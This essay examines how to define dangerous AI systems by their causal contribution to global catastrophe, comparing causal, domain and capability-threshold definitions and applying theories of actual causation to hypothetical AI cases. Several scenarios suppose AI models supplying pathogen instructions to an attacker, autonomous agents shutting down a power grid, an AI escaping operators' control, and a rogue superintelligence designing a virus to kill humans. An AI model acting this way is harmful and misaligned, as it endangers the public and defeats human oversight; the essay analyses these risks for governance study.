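# Defining dangerous AI systems by their causal contribution to global catastrophe

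## Three ways to say which AI systems matter for catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work which used to need human thought, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry, steering cars and carrying out long computer tasks with little supervision. Researchers, companies and governments worry that some of them could help cause a global catastrophe, meaning an event or process that does very great harm across the world. For example, a terrorist group might use one to design a pathogen, or a system might escape its operators' control. Most AI systems, such as spam filters, pose no such danger, so anyone who wants to study, test for or legislate against the danger has to say which systems they mean.

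There are three main ways to say which AI systems matter for catastrophe. A causal definition picks out AI systems by their actual or possible contribution to a catastrophic outcome. A domain definition picks them out by subject matter, such as biological weapons or cyber attack. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which people treat a model as dangerous, whether or not it has done harm.

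A government that wants to control dangerous chemicals has much the same choice. It can control any chemical that kills people. It can control a whole chemical family, such as organophosphates, which include both nerve agents and farm pesticides. Or it can control any acid above a certain concentration. The three lists would overlap a good deal, and the problems would involve substances that are on one list but not another.

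The same happens with AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) helps explain why by breaking a risk into a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A capability threshold is based only on the hazard, while a domain definition is based on the kind of chain that links hazard to consequence. Applying a causal definition means asking whether that chain could be completed and what the AI system adds along the way. Chin treats capabilities as hazards because they are dual-use. The knowledge that helps a weapon-maker also helps medical research, so a model can pass the threshold without ever contributing to a catastrophe.

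A causal definition also covers programs that might do badly on every test of general ability but could still cause a catastrophe. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* includes narrow AI, meaning software that is good at one thing and poor at the rest. One of its scenarios is a computer virus that scans a victim's mail, writes convincing messages in the same style and adapts itself to many kinds of hardware. If it got into the control systems of nuclear weapons, it would not need to infect many of them to cause a catastrophe.

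### Models, systems, uses and risks

People who disagree about definitions are sometimes defining different things. An AI model is the trained network, which is a large file of numbers. An AI system is the model together with the software, tools, permissions and people through which it acts. A model behind a chat window with no internet access and the same model with the passwords to a power company's network are two systems with very different chances of doing harm. A definition can also describe a use, such as facial recognition by the police, or a risk, which is the possibility of an outcome rather than a piece of technology.

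Causal definitions apply more naturally to systems than to models, because a model is a file that contributes nothing until someone runs it. But a regulator also has reason to care about the model, because anyone who obtains the file can build a new system around it.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) draw the boundary wider still in *Safety Cases*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to do serious harm in a particular setting. They apply it to an "AI macrosystem", meaning a collection of AI models, ordinary software and humans. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for changing how the company deploys the model. They count a macrosystem as causing a catastrophe if the catastrophe happens and would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of its AI systems.

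Many documents do not attach the test in this way. Their drafters define a catastrophic *risk* in causal words and then pick out the *systems* by some other means. California's SB 53 is a clear case, a law on the most advanced AI developers that took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). In the wording that a California Assembly committee reproduces, the risk is that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to deaths or injuries above a certain number. Yet a model counts as a frontier model because of the computation that went into it, more than 10^26 operations, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The causal phrase tells a company what to worry about, and the number of operations settles which models it has to worry about. A small specialised model falls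 outside, however much it might contribute to a disaster. (The drafters also define an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of machine-based "system", so the statute is no help in keeping those two apart.)

It is worth checking whether any document of this sort uses causal language to define which systems are in scope or only to describe what its authors fear.

### How much harm counts as catastrophic

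Definitions of "catastrophe" vary even more than definitions of "system". The five levels below come from the literature and the law, the last as reported in the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

| Where the level comes from | What it defines | Level of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Global catastrophe from AI | Human extinction or the end of civilization |
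| Common anchoring point in research on global catastrophic risk | Global catastrophe | Death of 10% or more of humanity |
| Chin | Catastrophic risk | For example, several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order |
| Clymer and colleagues | Catastrophe | A level to be specified, for example thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |

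About eight billion people are alive, so losing 10% of humanity would mean some 800 million deaths, or 16 million times the Californian figure. One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, one earthquake can kill thousands, and one storm can do billions of dollars of damage. These events can all happen within a single region, so the two lowest levels do not describe a global catastrophe. A toll of several million deaths is harder to classify, because it might come from a pandemic that reaches every country or from a war confined to one region.

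The low levels can still be reasonable for their own purposes. A legislature that wants companies to report trouble early has good reason to choose a level that events might reach well before a global catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues offer their figures only as an illustration, and they want evaluators to set a lower maximum probability for more severe catastrophes. But conclusions about one level don't carry over to another. For example, a company's estimate of "catastrophic risk" under a 50-death standard is not an estimate of the danger to civilization.

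A low death threshold also covers larger disasters, since anything that kills 800 million people also kills 51. But any death threshold could miss some of the outcomes that worry researchers most, because they need not involve many deaths. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists among them an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, under which most future people live badly. Chin's clause about the global order would cover such a regime, but it makes the test much vaguer.

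### What a definition has to do

How well a definition works depends on its purpose. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas, distinguishes three reasons for defining AI: to build it, to study it and to regulate it. Engineers want to agree on what belongs to their field and where it is heading. Researchers who study AI from the outside want to follow its effects on society. Regulators want a definition that companies and courts can use to determine whether a rule applies. A causal definition looks well suited to study because it identifies systems by their effects, but regulators need more than that.

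*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) derives six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law.

- A definition must not be overinclusive, that is, take in cases that the rule's objective gives no reason to regulate. This follows from the principle of proportionality.
- It must not be underinclusive and miss cases that belong inside, or the rule will not be effective.
- It must be precise, so that one can clearly determine whether a given case falls under it.
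- It must be understandable, ideally to people without expert knowledge. Both this and precision rest on the EU principle of legal certainty and on the US vagueness doctrine, under which a law fails if people of common intelligence have to guess at its meaning.
- It should be practicable: people should be able to apply it with little effort, from information they typically have.
- It should be flexible enough to survive technical progress. Practicability and flexibility are matters of good legislative practice, not of higher law.

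LawAI reports another requirement from the later debate, which is that it should be possible to classify a model before its release and preferably before anyone builds it. This requirement seems hard to give up for catastrophic harm, because a rule that applies only after the catastrophe can't protect anyone from it.

Schuett argues that the term "AI" is far too broad and vague to use in regulation. He proposes that lawmakers instead define the scope of regulation by the main causes of the risks they want to reduce. He sorts these into technical approaches (how someone made the system), applications (what people use it for) and capabilities (what it can do). The last two closely resemble the domain definition and the capability threshold, respectively. He finds all three precise, understandable and practicable, but underinclusive, because a risk rarely comes from one such factor alone. Capabilities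 are also overinclusive. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects, but the vending machine poses little danger. He suggests combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that the police use and that developers built with a particular training method.

He rates defining AI systems by their application as better on overinclusiveness, but that rating may not hold for catastrophe. He bases it on cases where lawmakers worry about the application itself, such as biased software in the courtroom. If the worry is a global catastrophe, a subject like biology includes a lot of harmless software.

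Schuett does not score a causal definition, but his criteria are easy to apply to one. If a law's purpose is to prevent global catastrophes, a definition that covers exactly the systems that would contribute to one is, almost by construction, neither overinclusive nor underinclusive. It is also flexible, since it names no technology. But an official cannot tell from a new model's documentation whether it would contribute to a catastrophe, so the definition does poorly on practicability and on classification before release. It is also only as precise as the word "contribute". Domain definitions and capability thresholds tend to be easy to apply but fit the purpose loosely.

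Even a criterion that seems easy to apply can be hard to apply in practice. For highly general future systems, Schuett suggests that lawmakers might use "recursive self-improvement", which he describes as an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance. Read literally, this description covers a chess program that gets better by playing against itself.

### When the stand-in drifts

A lawmaker who defines AI systems by domain, ability or computing power is using a proxy for their real concern. LawAI calls a mismatch between the proxy and the law's purpose "governance misspecification" and gives three examples from older technologies.

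In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. The controls became less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries and may have hurt the domestic industry. The Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s was meant to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space and banned placing them "in orbit", but Soviet engineers developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. In the early 2010s several US rules on drones and self-driving cars defined those machines too broadly or too narrowly, which led to inefficiency or repeal.

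The computer threshold went wrong because technology moved past it, and the treaty went wrong because somebody had a motive to build around its wording. Definitions of dangerous AI can go wrong in both ways. A compute threshold is the obvious example of a definition that technology could move past. LawAI calls it a potentially unstable proxy, since the amount of computation may not track the abilities that people worry about.

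The term "frontier AI" has a related weakness. It usually means the most advanced models at a given moment, so a model can drop out of the category when a competitor releases a better one, without becoming any safer. The forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* points out that models behind the frontier may also become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that more people, and a more varied set of them, will have access to those models. An expert quoted in the post is wary of any language suggesting that risks become catastrophic at one identifiable point.

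### Defining by impact, and the problem of hindsight

If stand-ins drift, why not define dangerous systems by their impact and be done with it? Some people have tried. Maas's review collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorts them into four groups:

- by the form of the AI, as with "artificial general intelligence", roughly a system with human-like breadth of ability;
- by the path of development, which is where he puts frontier models that one identifies by training compute;
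- by large-scale change in society, as with "transformative AI", which would bring a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution;
- by critical capabilities that create particular risks.

The causal definition has no group of its own. It logically belongs with the definitions by societal change, because it also starts from effects on the world and does not specify a system's inner workings. But the terms closest to it in content are in the fourth group. One version of "rogue AI" is an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. "Prepotent AI" is a system whose deployment would transform the human habitat at least as much as humanity has, and which humanity could not stop. Although both are listed as hazardous capabilities, their definitions mostly describe consequences.

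Maas objects that the impact-based terms may be usable only in retrospect, once the systems have had time to spread through the economy. This would make the terms reactive and less suitable for regulation. He finds the risk-based terms the most promising for regulators, but he cautions that many of them still need work and that nobody can be sure of having listed every dangerous capability in advance.

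Greaves, a philosopher, encounters the same difficulty in defining an existential catastrophe, meaning one about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. She considers defining it by its actual result, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under this definition, no one can ever be certain beforehand which events would qualify. Even someone who lived just after a worldwide totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might fall.

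The definition also covers some odd cases. Suppose you help a stranger across the road, which slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born. A century later, someone who would not otherwise have existed sets up a permanent dictatorship. Helping the stranger then counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this arguably a little strange but not clearly wrong, since it doesn't follow that anyone should have spent resources on stopping you. It would be a bigger problem for a definition of dangerous AI, because a translation program through which two future conspirators met would qualify, and a regulator couldn't usefully act on that.

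She considers requiring that the causal chain be predictable, or at least robust to small changes in the starting conditions. But a definition that requires predictability is already close to being about expected losses rather than actual ones, and she suggests that it may be more natural to use expected losses from the start. The definitions of rogue and prepotent AI are already closer to this approach, since they use "could" and "would". They avoid the objection from hindsight, because one can ask before release what a system could do. But "could" on its own is very broad, since almost any widely used program could play some part in some disaster.

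## What it means for an AI system to cause or contribute to a catastrophe

The meaning of "could cause a catastrophe" depends on what "cause" means. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes type causality from actual causality. Type causality is the subject of general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer", which scientists test across many people. A statement about one event, such as "the car's faulty brakes caused the accident", is about actual causality. So is the claim that a particular AI system caused a particular catastrophe, and there are four main accounts of when such a claim is true.

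The accounts agree about simple cases but disagree when more than one system would have done the damage. This disagreement matters a lot for AI because several companies tend to offer models with similar abilities at the same time.

### But-for dependence

A but-for cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened. David Hume described causes this way in 1748, and courts use the idea as a standard test in injury cases. The philosopher David Lewis made it precise in 1973. To test whether an outcome depends on X, one considers the possible world closest to ours in which X does not happen and checks whether the outcome still does. As Halpern and Pearl describe his view in *Causes and Explanations*, X also causes an outcome if a chain of events links the two and each event depends on the one before it.

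Suppose an attacker has a laboratory and money and wants to kill as many people as possible, but doesn't know how to grow a dangerous virus. He asks an AI model, which gives him working instructions, and the resulting pandemic kills millions. If nobody else would have told him, the model's answer is a but-for cause of the pandemic, as are the laboratory and the money. An outcome can have many but-for causes, and on this account an AI system contributes to a catastrophe when it is one of them.

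Suppose the attacker asks two AI models from different companies on the same afternoon, and each gives him everything he needs. If one model had not answered, he would have used the other's answer. So neither answer is a but-for cause, even though everything he knows about growing the virus came from the two models. This is called overdetermination, which means that each cause was enough to produce the outcome on its own. If a law covered only but-for causes, each company could escape it by showing that the other's model had also given him everything he needed.

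### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The NESS test from legal scholarship handles this case. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described the test, and Richard Wright developed it under the name NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) defines an event as a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of events that all happened, and that set is sufficient for the outcome but would not be sufficient without the event.

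In the attacker's case, one such set contains his intention, his laboratory, his supplies and A's instructions. This set is enough for a pandemic, but it wouldn't be without A's instructions, because B's aren't in the set to replace them. A's instructions are therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning, so are B's.

The test also works for small contributions. Suppose a hundred copies of an AI agent flood a hospital network with traffic, and any sixty would have been enough to bring it down. No single copy is a but-for cause. But each copy belongs to a set of sixty that was sufficient and would not have been sufficient without that copy, so each of the hundred is a cause under NESS.

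It is hard to say which conditions are "sufficient". Halpern discusses an example of Wright's in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Most people would say that David killed her. Yet the poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for her death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright answers that they are sufficient only if Pamela was also alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that they are just as sufficient without that condition, because Pamela dies whether or not she is still alive at that point. He adds that the list of conditions has no obvious end, since she must also not be immune to the poison. The attacker's instructions raise the same problem, because they were sufficient only if his freezer worked, his supplier delivered and no neighbour called the police.

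### Raising the probability

An attacker with perfect instructions can still fail, so it is often more realistic to define causation in terms of probability. On the probability-raising account, an event is a cause if the outcome is more probable with the event than without it (P(outcome | event) > P(outcome | no event)). If the attacker had a 2% chance of success alone and a 10% chance with the model's help, the help counts as a cause.

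The comparison has to be between the same attacker with and without the help. Criminals might happen to prefer one chatbot, so its users would commit more cyber attacks than other people even if the chatbot taught them nothing.

Whether models A and B count as causes depends on when one makes the comparison. Assume for simplicity that an attacker succeeds if either model gives him instructions and fails otherwise. If it is already settled that B will answer him, his chance of success is 100% with or without A's answer. If B is as likely to refuse as to answer, A's answer raises his chance from 50% to 100%. The same reasoning applies to B, so both models can count as causes while it is uncertain whether they will answer, but neither does once it is settled that both will.

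A model can also raise the probability of an outcome without causing it. Suppose a model helps one terrorist group plan to release a virus, but the plan fails, and a week later another group that never used AI releases the same virus. The model made a pandemic more likely but did not contribute to the one that happened. Treating any increase in probability as causation is therefore a serious fault when explaining a past event, but a less serious one for a regulator who has to decide about a model before release, when only probabilities are available.

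### Actual causation in structural equations

Halpern and Pearl's account keeps the but-for idea but lets one apply it under altered circumstances. One first describes the situation with variables and equations. (Researchers call these together a "causal model", which has nothing to do with AI models.) For the attacker, the variables are:

- U, the background: his plans, his laboratory, his supplies, and whatever determines whether each AI model answers him;
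- A, which is 1 if AI model A gives him working instructions and 0 if it does not;
- B, the same for AI model B;
- C, which is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not.

Either set of instructions is enough, so the equation for the catastrophe is C = max(A, B). In the actual case A = 1 and B = 1, so C = 1.

An equation of this kind works in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. A and B determine C, but changing C by some other means would not change A or B. To find out what would have happened if A had refused, we set A to 0, leave everything else alone and recalculate, which gives C = max(0, 1) = 1. Setting B to 0 instead gives C = max(1, 0) = 1. This calculation is the but-for test, and neither model passes it because C stays at 1 in both cases.

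Halpern and Pearl replace it with three conditions.

1. The cause and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables, which they call a contingency, under which the outcome depends on the cause. If one changes the cause, the outcome disappears. If one keeps the cause, the outcome stays, and it has to stay even if one applies only part of the contingency or puts variables on the path from cause to outcome back to their actual values.
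3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, "the model answered and the attacker sneezed" would also qualify.

Under the contingency B = 0, the catastrophe depends on A, because C = 0 when A = 0 and C = 1 when A = 1. The other requirements also hold, so A = 1 is a cause. B = 1 is also a cause, by the same argument with A and B exchanged.

If the attacker had needed both models, perhaps because A explained how to grow the virus and only B explained how to spread it, the equation would be C = min(A, B). Setting either variable to 0 would then prevent the catastrophe, so each answer would be a but-for cause.

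Halpern changed the second condition in 2015. His modified definition allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Since B was actually 1, one can no longer set it to 0 when testing whether A = 1 is a cause, and A = 1 by itself no longer qualifies. The cause is now the combination of A = 1 and B = 1, because changing both prevents the catastrophe. Each answer is "part of a cause", and Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. It seems natural to say that something contributed to an outcome if it was part of its cause, so "contribute" may cover models A and B even on a definition where "cause" does not.

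Even this result depends on which variables we use to describe the situation. Suppose we add variables for whether the attacker worked from A's instructions alone, from B's alone or from both. In an example with the same structure, Halpern shows that each event then becomes a full cause again, because without it the outcome would have come about by a different mechanism. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgments of actual causation are therefore subjective. Halpern and Pearl regard this as an advantage because it makes people argue about which description of the world is better, as they say lawyers already do.

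The theory of actual causation has no settled version. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, but he also mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on them, and he defends a rival definition himself.

### When one system gets there first

In a case of pre-emption, one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced a moment later. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had missed.

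An AI version might have two autonomous agents, run by different criminal groups, that both break into the control system of a continent's power grid. Agent 1 shuts the grid down. Agent 2 arrives a minute later with the same plan and finds the grid already off. Let S1 and S2 record whether each agent attacks, D1 and D2 whether each one shuts the grid down, and G whether the grid fails. The equations are:

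- D1 = S1
- D2 = 1 if S2 = 1 and D1 = 0, and otherwise D2 = 0
- G = max(D1, D2)

In the actual case both agents attack, so D1 = 1, D2 = 0 and G = 1. Setting S1 to 0 changes D1 to 0 and D2 to 1, and the grid still fails. So agent 1 is not a but-for cause of the blackout, even though it alone produced it.

The structural account gives a better answer. Agent 2 never actually shut anything down, so the account lets us hold D2 at 0. Setting S1 to 0 then keeps the grid running, so Agent 1's attack is a cause. Agent 2's attack doesn't pass the same test. It would have to bring the grid down without Agent 1's attack, even with D2 at its actual value of 0, and it doesn't.

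This only works because the equations include D1 and D2. With S1, S2 and G alone, the equation would be G = max(S1, S2), which has the same form as the equation for models A and B, and both agents would count as causes. Halpern concludes that blaming one party rather than another requires a fact that would have been different if the other party had done it. In a shooting, this might be the side on which the bullet entered the body. With AI agents, it might be a log of which agent sent the shutdown command.

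Pre-emption is also a problem for probability-raising. Suppose Agent 2's attacks succeed 90% of the time, but it holds back whenever it sees another agent attacking. Agent 1's attacks succeed only 50% of the time. By attacking, Agent 1 lowers the chance of a blackout from 90% to 50%. If its attack succeeds, Agent 1 has caused the blackout even though attacking made one less likely.

| Test | Both AI models needed | Either AI model enough | Agent 1 gets there first |
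|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Both are causes | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| NESS | Both are causes | Both are causes | Agent 1, and arguably Agent 2 too |
| Probability-raising | Both are causes | Both, if judged before the other model's answer is settled | Depends on the success rates |
| Halpern and Pearl | Both are causes | Both are causes | Agent 1 only |
| Halpern's 2015 version | Both are causes | Each is part of a cause | Agent 1 only |

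As the last column shows, defining dangerous systems by what they have caused would miss Agent 2. It caused nothing, but it is at least as dangerous as Agent 1 and, with the success rates above, more dangerous. Halpern and Pearl say their definition is for looking back at a known series of events, and that asking what could cause changes in something else is a different, forward-looking question. A causal definition meant to prevent catastrophes has to cover Agent 2, so it can't rely on actual causation alone.

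### Degrees of responsibility

All four accounts treat causation as yes or no, which seems too crude when one system did nearly everything and another was one of hundreds. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for anything that isn't a cause and 1/(k+1) for a cause, where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause.

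The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each of the six could have changed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters have to switch before any one vote matters, so k = 5 and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

If AI model B had refused, the outcome would have depended on model A. That is one change, so k = 1 and A's degree is 1/2, as is B's. In the case of the hundred agents and the hospital network, forty others would have to stop before any one copy became essential, so k = 40 and each copy's degree is 1/41.

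These numbers can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the blame. When the attacker needs both models, for example, each has a degree of 1, and the total is 2. In the power grid case, Agent 1's degree depends on which scenarios count as reasonable. It is 1 if they include one where Agent 2 attacks but fails for no reason. If that scenario is excluded, the nearest alternative is that Agent 2 never attacks, and Agent 1's degree drops to 1/2.

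Some evidence suggests that people think about responsibility in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group that had played a counting game. The Chockler–Halpern measure predicted their answers better than either a simple but-for test or a measure of how far each player's count was from the right one. But Halpern concedes that the definition is naive and mentions alternatives. One is 1/2^k, which also gives 1/2 for two models but 1/4 rather than 1/3 for three. Another depends on how many different changes would make the cause essential.

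A scale like this would be a poor way to decide which AI systems to regulate. If ten companies each release a model that gives full instructions, each model has a degree of 1/10, and a rule that exempted low degrees would exempt all ten. Chockler and Halpern treat low degrees as a sign of fault tolerance in engineering, because a design in which each part has a degree of 1/3 can survive two failures. Similarly, an attacker with access to ten such models can still succeed if nine of them refuse to help.

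### A definition written for AI

Clymer and colleagues define "cause" for use in safety cases, which are arguments that the probability of AI systems causing a catastrophe stays below some limit, for example 0.1%, over a set period. They count AI systems as causing a catastrophe if it "would have been unlikely to occur" without direct involvement by AI systems that belong to the macrosystem or originate from it.

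This is the but-for test with "unlikely" in place of "impossible". The change is sensible because we can rarely be sure that a disaster would not have happened anyway. But it isn't clear what the probability should take into account.

On an unconditional reading, the relevant probability is how likely the catastrophe would have been without the AI system, as judged before anyone knew it would happen. The definition gives no figure for "unlikely", so the examples here use less than 50%. A system that raised the probability from 10% to 11% would count as the cause if the catastrophe happened, but one that raised it from 60% to 99% would not, even though it made far more difference. This is because the definition doesn't compare the probabilities with and without the system. Even a system that lowered the probability from 10% to 5% would count, as long as it was directly involved. Taken literally,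 this reading also makes AI the cause of an asteroid strike, since the strike was always unlikely, unless one adds that AI must have played a part.

One could instead ask how probable it is that the catastrophe would have happened without the system, given that it did happen with it. If the system never prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have occurred, this is the probability without the system divided by the probability with it. For the rise from 10% to 11%, this is 10/11, or about 91%. The catastrophe would probably have happened anyway, so the system is not the cause, which seems right. But for the rise from 60% to 99%, it is 60/99, or about 61%, so that system still does not count as the cause. In general, a system qualifies only if it more than doubles the probability. No system can do that if the probability without it is already 50% or higher, however much danger it adds.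 An obvious fix is to use the difference between the two probabilities, which is the marginal risk.

The definition also gives odd results for AI models A and B, because the results depend on who owns the models even when the attacker and victims are the same. If one company owns both, they belong to the same macrosystem, and there would have been no pandemic without it, so it counts as a cause. If two companies own them, the pandemic would still have been likely without either company's macrosystem alone, so neither counts as a cause.

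### What "direct" leaves out

Clymer and colleagues do not define "direct involvement", but they say that a catastrophe can come from human misuse, AI systems acting autonomously, or a combination of the two. So an AI system can be directly involved even when a human decision comes between its output and the harm. The words "originate from" presumably also cover a stolen copy of a model that somebody runs elsewhere.

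The word "direct" seems to exclude cases in which an AI system matters but does nothing towards the catastrophe. For example, a government might bomb a rival's data centres because it fears what the rival is building there, and a nuclear war might follow. The AI system would be a but-for cause of the war without having done anything to bring it about. AI systems might also put millions of people out of work, and the unrest might end in a civil war. These systems would have acted, but only by doing ordinary jobs. A program that translated messages between two conspirators is harder to classify, because its output was part of the plot, but so was the telephone network.

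A practical reason to leave such cases out is that a developer can test what its system does when someone asks for a weapon but can't test how a foreign government will react to the system's existence. Still, people who worry about AI worry about wars and social collapse as well as weapons, and a safety case that uses this definition could be sound without addressing the first two.

Developers following this method would replace the general claim with specific ones, such as that nobody will get a model's weights off the server. Evaluators would then not have to argue about what "direct" means in each case, but whoever writes the list of specific claims would have to decide that beforehand.

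### Catastrophes that AI fails to prevent

Turchin and Denkenberger's classification includes catastrophes that happen because of AI's "non-existence or non-action". Their main example is biotechnology. They expect dangerous techniques to become available to thousands of potential biohackers, who could create thousands of pathogens, and they doubt that humanity could control this threat without superintelligent AI. They argue that delaying such AI for decades out of fear of it would increase other catastrophic risks.

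Omissions can be causes. Halpern gives the case of a doctor who forgets to treat a patient, so the patient is still ill the next day. But the hospital has 100 doctors, and any of them could have treated the patient, so by the but-for test all 100 omissions are causes.

Halpern's solution is to rank possible situations by how normal they are, and to consider only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. Doctors normally treat the patients assigned to them and don't treat other people's patients. So the omission by the patient's own doctor is a cause, and the omissions by the other 99 doctors are not.

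The same approach works for an AI system that fails to act. Suppose a health agency uses one to watch hospital records for new outbreaks, and it misses the start of a pandemic. Its failure to raise the alarm is a cause because the agency was using it for that purpose, unlike a chess program that also raised no alarm.

But whether the system caused the pandemic is a different question from whether its failure to raise an alarm did. If the agency would otherwise have kept human analysts who would have spotted the outbreak, installing the system was a but-for cause of the disaster. If nobody would otherwise have been watching, installing it made no difference, even though a better system would have saved millions of people.

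The case where an AI system was never built is different, because there is no system to classify. If nobody builds the AI that would have stopped the biohackers, we should examine the decision not to build it. That decision matters when considering how fast to develop AI, but it can't help anyone sort existing systems into dangerous and safe.

Normality also matters for claims that an AI system *prevented* a catastrophe. If an AI filter blocks an order for dangerous DNA after the customer has already abandoned his plan, most people would say that the filter prevented nothing. Yet the public is safe if either the customer gives up or the filter works. This is the same "either is enough" equation as for AI models A and B, where Halpern and Pearl's conditions count both models as causes. Halpern concludes from a similar case, involving an antidote to a poison that nobody used, that equations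 alone aren't enough to determine what caused what.

### Is the power station a cause too?

An AI model can't run without electricity, so if its answer is a but-for cause of the pandemic, the power station is too, and so are the chip factory and the attacker's parents. The NESS test doesn't exclude the power station, since electricity is a necessary element of the same sufficient set. If every such cause counts, a causal definition covers almost every technology in the modern economy.

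Some upstream events can be ruled out as causes without any special principle, because they made no difference to the outcome. In one of Halpern's examples, an engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on and the train still arrives, so on the simplest description her decision is not a cause of its arrival. The attacker's choice between two equally good data centres would be similar. But electricity did make a difference, so excluding it requires a further principle.

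**Foreseeability.** Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the agent should expect to have, given what it believes before acting. Suppose the developer of model A knows that an attacker will ask models A and B for instructions, and thinks B is as likely to refuse as to help. A's degree of responsibility would be 1 if B refuses and 1/2 if B helps, so the developer's degree of blame is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. A power company that sees a one-in-a-billion chance of its electricity running the fatal computation has a degree of blame of at most one in a billion.

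This handles electricity well, but it favors developers who know less about their models. A developer who never tests a model for dangerous knowledge might honestly see no risk. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill patients with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is zero given what he knew, but high given what he should have known. Applying the second standard to AI requires deciding which tests a developer should have run. It also makes the definition depend on developers as well as systems, so two identical models could be classified differently because their developers had access to different evidence.

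**Proximity.** The law often treats a cause as too remote if the harm came about only through someone else's later deliberate act or a very improbable event. In Halpern's example, which he takes from Hart and Honoré, Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob then drops a cigarette in it. The law counts Anne's act as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he was malicious. This rule would exclude the power station, because the attacker's deliberate act comes between it and the pandemic. Unfortunately, it would exclude the AI model for the same reason, along with nearly every other case of misuse.

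Turchin and Denkenberger suggest something close to proximity. They write that most accidents have a main contributor whose failure or malevolence is the direct cause, and that most prevention efforts should focus on that contributor. They apply this to a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car, where they think the obvious thing to improve was the software's ability to recognise pedestrians. This approach works less well for the pandemic, where the main contributor is plainly the attacker, but it may be much easier to change a model that millions of people use than to find one man with a laboratory.

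**Abnormality.** Lawyers distinguish causes from mere conditions. Oxygen is the usual example of a condition, because a forest can't burn without it but nobody lists it as a cause of a forest fire. Halpern explains the distinction by normality. Oxygen's presence is so much more normal than its absence that there is no point in considering a world without it. The same is true of the electricity that an AI model runs on. But a world in which the model refuses to help a mass murderer is at least as normal as one in which it helps, so the model's answer remains a cause.

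This seems the most promising of the three replies, because it separates the model from the power station without excusing misuse. But what counts as normal depends on frequency, moral judgments and agreed conventions, and Halpern admits that one can make any causal claim false by choosing a suitable ranking. Frequency is a particular problem for AI because, if every laboratory comes to use AI at every step of its work, the help a model gives an attacker may start to look as normal as oxygen. Conventions are a problem for lawmakers. Halpern notes that when a seat belt breaks in an extreme crash, people blame the crash if the belt met the legal standard, but can blame the belt if it didn't. That works because the standard already exists, whereas legislators writing the first standard for an AI system can't use it to decide what is normal.

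## Judging a contribution in advance, and against what baseline

A regulator deciding about an unreleased model has no past event to examine, so a causal definition used before release must cover contributions that may never happen.

### "Did", "could" and "probably would"

Suppose a model gives anyone who asks complete instructions for growing a dangerous virus. It *could* contribute to a pandemic, because at least one series of steps leads from its answers to one. Whether it *probably would* contribute depends on who can use it, what they want and what else they need. If only a dozen vetted researchers have access, it probably wouldn't. It *did* contribute only if a pandemic happened and its answers were among the causes.

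In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that *could* do catastrophic harm. He argues that a superintelligent AI (one smarter than humans in all areas) would meet this definition if it pursued goals that did not strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. For example, if asked to fix climate change, such a system might design a virus to kill much of the human population, because humans are the main obstacle.

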